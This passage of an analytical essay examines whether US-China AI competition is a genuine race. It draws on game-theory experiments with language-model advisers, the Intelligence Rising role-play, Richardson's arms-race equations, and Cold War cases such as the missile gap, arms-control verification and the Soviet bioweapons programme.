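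The advice also depended on the form of the question. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models reached the best joint outcome about 11 percentage points less often in prisoner's dilemmas and games of chicken. When they gave only the numbers for the prisoner's dilemmas, the models reached the equilibrium, in which both sides defect, 91 per cent of the time. A minister might therefore get more aggressive advice if staff summarise a crisis in a table of payoffs than if they describe it in words.

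Changes meant to help had mixed effects. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points. But in games of chicken, contracts raised the share of mutual crashes from 6 to 38 per cent. When told that the other side would swerve, the language models often drove straight on. Trust similarly encourages racing in the game-of-chicken version of the RAND model.

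These tendencies matter because officials have begun to consult such systems. Cobben and colleagues cite a 2025 news report that the commander of the US Eighth Army was looking to generative AI to inform how he leads. If one government relied on Claude Opus 4.5 and its rival on Grok 4.1 Fast, the first would usually hold back while the second raced, which is the first government's worst outcome in a prisoner's dilemma. The test measures what is best for both sides together, so a model with a high score can still give bad advice to one side.

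The results are weak evidence about states. GPT-5.1, one of the 15 models tested, wrote the situations to fit particular games, so the results cannot show which game the United States and China are playing. The models also had nothing at stake, played each game only once and had no legislature or generals to persuade. If governments came to follow their models' advice closely, the models' habits would be better evidence of how states behave.

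### Role-play with governments and companies

Role-play exercises can include elements that simpler experiments leave out, such as secret projects, theft, elections and treaties. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that three of them ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort, openly or in secret. The most advanced AI in the game would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team builds it, a dice roll helps decide whether it is safe.

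Sessions usually had 8 to 12 players, who came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups. Five larger sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. In at least 39 sessions, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

In the game sessions, companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it in their own research. Spying and the theft of models or research secrets were among the most common events. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one team usually cheated. In quite a few sessions, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. No team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered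 that choice in almost every session. When the game ended well, teams had almost always coordinated, sometimes by pausing before anyone reached the point of deploying the most advanced AI.

These results resemble what the race argument predicts, but the game's rules produced some of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and governments usually lagged behind, as expected. After teams signed a treaty, the facilitator could ask each of them in private whether it wanted to comply or cheat, so a team could cheat just by saying so. A real government would have to plan its cheating and hide it from inspectors and its own staff. Players could also destroy the game's world without real consequences, and some may have wanted to see how the story ended.

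The facilitators had a large influence too. They decided whether the players' improvised plans worked, and they also designed the game and wrote up the findings. They had filled in records for only 17 of the 43 sessions and relied partly on memory for the rest, so most of the patterns they reported have no exact counts. Players, who were mostly European or American, tended to portray China as at least as careful about safety as the United States, but their portrayal isn't evidence of how the Chinese government would act.

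The exercise is more useful for finding possibilities than for estimating how likely they are. In some sessions, a theft on the last turn gave the trailing side the leader's technology. Most formal models leave out such reversals, but a government that plans to race for a secure lead should consider them.

### How to test the collective action claim

None of these four studies shows whether shared risk pushes players into a race that all of them would rather avoid. A simple experiment could. Give each of two players £10. Either can speed up, which earns that player £1.50 for certain but adds to the chance of a disaster in which both lose their £10. If both hold back, nothing changes. The expected gains and losses depend on how much risk each player adds:

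| Risk added by each player who speeds up | Speed up alone | Hold back alone | Both speed up | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | +£1.00 | −£0.50 | +£0.50 | Both race and both gain |
| 10 percentage points | +£0.50 | −£1.00 | −£0.50 | Both race and both lose |
| 20 percentage points | −£0.50 | −£2.00 | −£2.50 | Neither races |

Only the middle row is a collective action problem. Before playing, the pair could also vote on a binding rule that makes both hold back. Players maximising their expected earnings would support the rule in the middle row and oppose it in the top row. If players in the middle row held back without a rule, or raced and voted against one, the theory's predictions would have been wrong even with payoffs chosen to suit it.

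A comparison group could face the same choices, but with each player's added risk applying only to that player's own £10. With 10 percentage points of added risk, a player would still gain 50p on average by speeding up, but would no longer harm anyone else. If people sped up more often in this group, concern for the other player must have held some of them back when the risk was shared. If they sped up equally often, they were probably ignoring the harm to others, as is assumed in the race argument.

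Other versions of the experiment could make the players more like governments. Teams could decide by majority vote, or under a leader who leaves before the results arrive. The experimenters could also wait before telling players what a rival chose, to test whether slow detection makes restraint harder, as Fudenberg and Koh's models predict. Even then, the players would risk a few pounds, while a government that falls behind may fear for the country's survival.

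Experimenters set the payoffs in these games, however realistic the players, so the results can't settle the main dispute about the United States and China, which is over what their payoffs are. To study that question, researchers could confidentially ask current and former officials in both countries to rank four outcomes: both countries hold back, both race, only their own country races, or only the other does. They could also ask how likely each official thought the other government was to hold back. Some officials would not answer honestly, and the most powerful might decline to take part.

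## What past arms races show

Governments rarely reveal whether they prefer a race or a joint slowdown. For past arms races, however, historians have archives and memoirs and know the outcome, so they can check whether rivals armed because of each other and whether those rivals had the preferences game theorists assumed.

### Richardson's equations

Two models have shaped most research on arms races, according to Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*. One is the prisoner's dilemma. The other is a pair of equations by Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist and Quaker who began working on the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. If *x* and *y* are the arms of two countries, they change over time as follows:

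d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

- *k* and *l* measure *reaction*, how strongly each country responds to the other's arms.
- *a* and *b* measure *fatigue*, how strongly the burden of its own arms holds each country back.
- *g* and *h* measure *grievance*, the hostility that makes each country arm even against an unarmed rival. A negative figure means goodwill.

The two countries settle at a stable level of arms if *ab* is greater than *kl*, meaning that fatigue outweighs reaction. If *kl* is greater, any grievance makes both build-ups grow without limit. In the table below, each country starts with 20 units of arms and has a grievance of 10.

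| Years | Stable: fatigue 0.4, reaction 0.2 | Unstable: fatigue 0.2, reaction 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 39 | 140 |
| 10 | 46 | 467 |
| Eventually | 50 | No limit |

In the stable case, each country would settle at 25 if it ignored the other. Reacting to each other doubles their arms, which is wasteful, but the build-up still stops.

In the unstable case, goodwill can lead to disarmament instead of a race. If *g* and *h* are both −10 and each country starts with 40 units, both disarm completely in about eight years. If each starts with 60, both reach 100 in the same time. The outcome depends on where the countries start, as in a stag hunt.

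Faria and Martynyuk (2026) added a delay before each country responds, in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*. By their formula, the stable case above stays stable only if the delay is shorter than about 2.6 years. With a longer delay, the countries overshoot and take turns being ahead by ever wider margins. If all the rates were ten times as high, the limit would be about three months.

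Faria and Martynyuk conclude that peace is impossible once reaction time passes some threshold, even if both sides want it. This conclusion is too strong, because their equations describe levels of arms, not decisions to go to war. Faria and Martynyuk also assume that a country notices its own costs as slowly as its rival's weapons. If each country felt its own costs immediately, as a finance ministry probably would, no delay in noticing the rival's weapons could upset the balance.

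### Whether rivals really react to each other

Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two alliances that fought the First World War. Their spending grew exponentially between 1908 and 1914, as in the model's unstable case, and he took this as support. But Smith points out that other causes would produce the same curve. Arms makers and generals might have pushed up each side's budget every year, whatever the other side did. AI spending is hard to interpret for the same reason. American and Chinese companies have both greatly increased their investment in data centres, but the figures would look much the same if each country's companies were chasing customers and ignoring the other country.

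Later economists tested more directly whether a country spends more when its rival does, after allowing for other causes. Smith reports that most surveys of this work find only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's kind. India and Pakistan fitted the pattern fairly well from 1962 to 1997, but it seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

Using data on 136 countries from 1988 to 2003, Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009), in *Determining Military Expenditures*, found that hostile countries' spending had a small and statistically insignificant effect on a country's own military spending. Outside the main Cold War alliances, countries did spend more when their neighbours and other regional powers did, but this might reflect a wish to keep up with the latest equipment rather than fear of attack. Dunne and colleagues add that even the evidence for a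 race between the United States and the Soviet Union depends heavily on how researchers set up the test.

These results cast more doubt on the idea that states react to each other by a fixed rule than on the idea that they react at all. Dunne and Smith argue in *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007) that the strength of the reaction is unlikely to stay constant. A government might ignore its rival's budget for ten years and then respond sharply to one new weapon, and a study of yearly budgets would mostly miss that response.

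*The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2021) goes further and argues that US-Soviet history does not fit a pattern of action and reaction at all. The book, published by a hawkish American think tank, holds that American restraint, for example over missile defence, did not bring Soviet restraint. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, made a similar complaint in 1979: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

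If Brown was right, arming was the Soviet Union's dominant strategy. But both sides in a prisoner's dilemma prefer joint restraint to a joint race, so the failure of one-sided restraint does not show that a binding agreement would have failed.

### The atomic bomb project

In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an extremely powerful new kind of bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested in it. Fear of a German bomb brought many refugee scientists into the American project. But in 1942 German officials decided that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and their scientists continued only a modest effort to build a reactor.

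In November 1944, an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory the next month because he thought the reason for his work was gone, but his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, later testified that its staff had never worked harder to speed up the project than after the German surrender.

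The case contradicts the sixth premise of the race argument, that if one state stops, others will build the technology anyway. Had the United States stopped in 1942, Germany would almost certainly still have had no bomb when the war ended. The case is also hard to reconcile with the idea that a state stays in the race only because its rival is racing, since the Americans continued after learning that Germany was not.

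Defenders of the premise can answer that the United States had other enemies and rivals. It was still fighting Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, which did build a bomb and tested it in 1949. But Stalin gave the work top priority only after Hiroshima, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed an American design that spies had passed on. The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb even if the United States had not, but later.

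In a stag hunt, a state that learns its rival is holding back should hold back too. The United States may have carried on because it wanted the bomb for its own sake, in which case it was not playing a stag hunt. Or the project may have continued through its own momentum. Frank (1986), in *The Nuclear Arms Race and the Psychology of Power*, argued that a weapons programme continues almost automatically once a government has funded it. In March 1945 James Byrnes, a senior official, warned Roosevelt that the cost was approaching $2 billion and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed. This domestic pressure had nothing to do with Germany. An American AI project might similarly continue despite good evidence that China was not competing with it.

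### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. In 1958 American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 by about 1962, but in 1961 it had four.

People on both sides stood to gain from the high estimates. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to look strong. The US air force, which would operate the new American missiles, expected more Soviet ones than the army and navy did. Democrats, including Senator John F. Kennedy, accused President Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind. Eisenhower doubted there was a gap, partly because of photographs from secret flights over the Soviet Union, but he could not publish them without revealing the flights.

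In the early years of the supposed missile gap, analysts had no pictures of much of the Soviet Union and could not rule out hidden missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had largely settled the question. *The Nuclear Seduction* (Schwartz and Derber, 1989) calls the gap faked, which is too strong for the early years but closer to the truth for 1961. Kennedy, by then president, knew that the United States was ahead, but his government still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, reportedly thought this was the smallest number Congress would accept.

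The false estimate also helped to create a real competitor. The Soviet Union was far behind and now knew that the Americans had found out. It put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, and by the early 1970s it had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States. The American build-up was only part of the cause, because Soviet leaders had other motives, such as protecting Cuba.

A small error can start a race. In the RAND model's stag hunt, a state needs about 53 per cent trust in its rival to hold back, so an interest group that lowers the government's estimate from 60 per cent to 50 leads the state to race.

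Governments also sometimes underestimate their rivals. Wohlstetter (1974) found that after the missile gap, American forecasts regularly put future Soviet offensive forces too low. An official who discounted every warning because of the missile gap would have been wrong for most of the 1960s.

### The perceptual dilemma

In the missile gap, Americans misjudged how many weapons the Soviet Union had. The American psychologist Scott Plous thought each superpower also misjudged what the other wanted. His *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities* (1985) used a survey of US senators and of people who stood in for the Soviet political elite, along with public declarations by both governments. Each side said it preferred joint disarmament to any other outcome, but thought the other side most wanted to be the only one armed.

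Plous called this a *perceptual dilemma*. In Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, he defined it by three conditions, which hold for both sides:

1. Each prefers joint arms reductions to every other outcome.
2. Each wants above all to avoid disarming while the other arms.
3. Each believes that the other would most like to arm alone.

The first two conditions fit a stag hunt, and the third makes each side think its rival is playing something closer to a prisoner's dilemma. The same thing happens in the RAND model when both countries have a racing cost of 3 but each thinks the other's is 1.

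| Payoff to a country | Both restrain | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its real payoffs | 6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3 |
| What its rival thinks they are | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5 |

Each country therefore expects its rival to race, so it races too. Both end up with 3, although both would prefer 6, and each sees its rival race as it expected.

When two countries race, neither can tell from the racing whether the other is hostile or frightened, because either kind of rival would race. A country would learn more from seeing its rival show restraint, because a hostile rival would be much less likely to hold back first. Plous therefore proposed a clear series of disarmament steps with a time limit.

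Plous (1987), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, compared two strategies in an experiment. The first matched the other player's moves. The second began with unconditional cooperation and then switched to matching. The initial cooperation won more cooperation in return in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma, as one would expect, since a player in a prisoner's dilemma does better by exploiting it.

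With the numbers above, holding back for one round while the rival races lowers a state's payoff by 1.6. If the rival then holds back too, each later round is worth 6 instead of 3. With five rounds to follow, holding back first raises the state's expected total payoff if the chance that the rival will do the same is above about 11 per cent. This assumes that a state can catch up after losing a round. A government that expects a decisive advantage in AI would not accept that assumption.

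The survey evidence is weaker than the logic. Senators may have said they preferred disarmament because it sounded better, and the Soviet respondents only stood in for the people who made the decisions. For the 1993 paper, members of the Australian Parliament and the Israeli Knesset estimated what American and Soviet leaders wanted, so their answers show how outsiders saw the superpowers. Plous himself thought both sides' preferences had resembled a prisoner's dilemma for much of the Cold War.

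Two episodes late in the Cold War tested his proposal. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. It refused, and he resumed testing after an 18-month pause. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service abroad, and Gorbachev replied with similar cuts eight days later. By then the Cold War was nearly over, so Bush's gesture may have worked because the two governments had already stopped fearing each other.

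### Limits that satellites could check

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers and, in a separate treaty, to limit missile defences. They were still enemies, and neither allowed the other's inspectors on its territory. Each checked compliance with its own satellites, which could count missile silos and submarines, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

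The agreements are good evidence against a strong form of the fifth premise, that no state can check whether others are keeping an agreement. Later events support this. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty on defences did not allow one. The Soviet Union never finished the radar. It denied the breach for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

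But the 1972 freeze limited only what satellites could count, so it left out the warheads inside each missile. Both countries fitted more warheads to each missile and had thousands more warheads by 1980. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that America's rivals arm because of hostile political aims and use arms control to gain an advantage. The growth in warheads is weak evidence for this, since the United States was the first to put several independently aimed warheads on one missile.

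Arms limits can also end. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002, and New START, the last binding limit on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 (Echo Group, 2026). Satellites could still count launchers on both dates. The ability to check compliance had made the agreements possible, but it did not make the two governments want to keep them.

### A ban that nobody could check

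The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. It provides for no inspections. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when one of its senior scientists defected to Britain, and President Yeltsin of Russia admitted the breach in 1992.

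The breach went largely undetected for well over a decade, even though the weapons programme was huge and had killed people in a city. Biological weapons work was easy to disguise because a plant that makes vaccines needs much of the same equipment as one that makes weapons. AI poses the same problem because the same data centre can train a model for hospitals or for cyberattacks.

Even so, the United States stayed out of the race. President Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, before any treaty required it, because his advisers thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. In terms of the earlier games, restraint was America's dominant strategy, so it required neither trust nor inspectors. The large Soviet breach did not change the balance of power. A secret breach of an AI agreement would matter much more if it gave the violator a decisive lead.

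The Soviet programme also resembled a perceptual dilemma in some ways. Ken Alibek, one of its leaders, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have shown him that they were not, but the officials who set up the programme may have wanted the weapons anyway.

### Missiles and software

An agreement to limit AI would lack much of what made the missile agreements workable. A missile silo stays in one place for decades, but a thief or an official can copy a trained model onto a few disks. A limit on chips might also shift the competition to better algorithms, much as the limit on missile launchers shifted it to warheads.

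Civilian use makes restraint harder too. Missiles earn nothing, so the superpowers could save money by limiting them. AI brings in revenue, which in Richardson's terms means less fatigue. If fatigue in the stable case above fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the build-up would become unstable even though neither country feared the other more. The US government was also the only customer for its long-range missiles and could stop ordering them, whereas limiting AI would mean restraining companies that have millions of other customers.

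People who doubt that the race is real draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. If most AI is civilian, a rival's progress is less threatening than a new missile, and some of it is useful to everyone, so reaction should be weaker. If reaction fell from 0.2 to 0.05 in the example, the build-up would be stable again, even with fatigue at 0.1. Rivals can also test the models that private firms release, whereas nobody in Washington could test a Soviet missile in 1958. And a national law could relieve much of the pressure that American companies put on one another.

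The sceptics' case is stronger for AI that companies sell openly than for a secret government project to automate AI research. Such a project would have no customers to reveal its progress and would resemble the atomic bomb project more than the market for office software. Koubi (1999) argues in *Military Technology Races* that great powers often compete for better weapons because one innovation can shift the balance of power. Her example is the American plan in the 1980s for a missile shield, which might have made much of the Soviet arsenal useless if it had succeeded.

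Statistical studies of past arms races help little with this kind of race. Dunne and Smith note that researchers have mostly studied races in which both sides build up the same things, because these are easiest to measure. According to Smith, the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator argue that Richardson's approach fails for technologies with increasing returns, where each addition to a country's effort brings more than the last. The stronger side then tends to pull further ahead. But there may also be more than one equilibrium, so an arms control agreement might move both sides from a high level of arms to a lasting low one.
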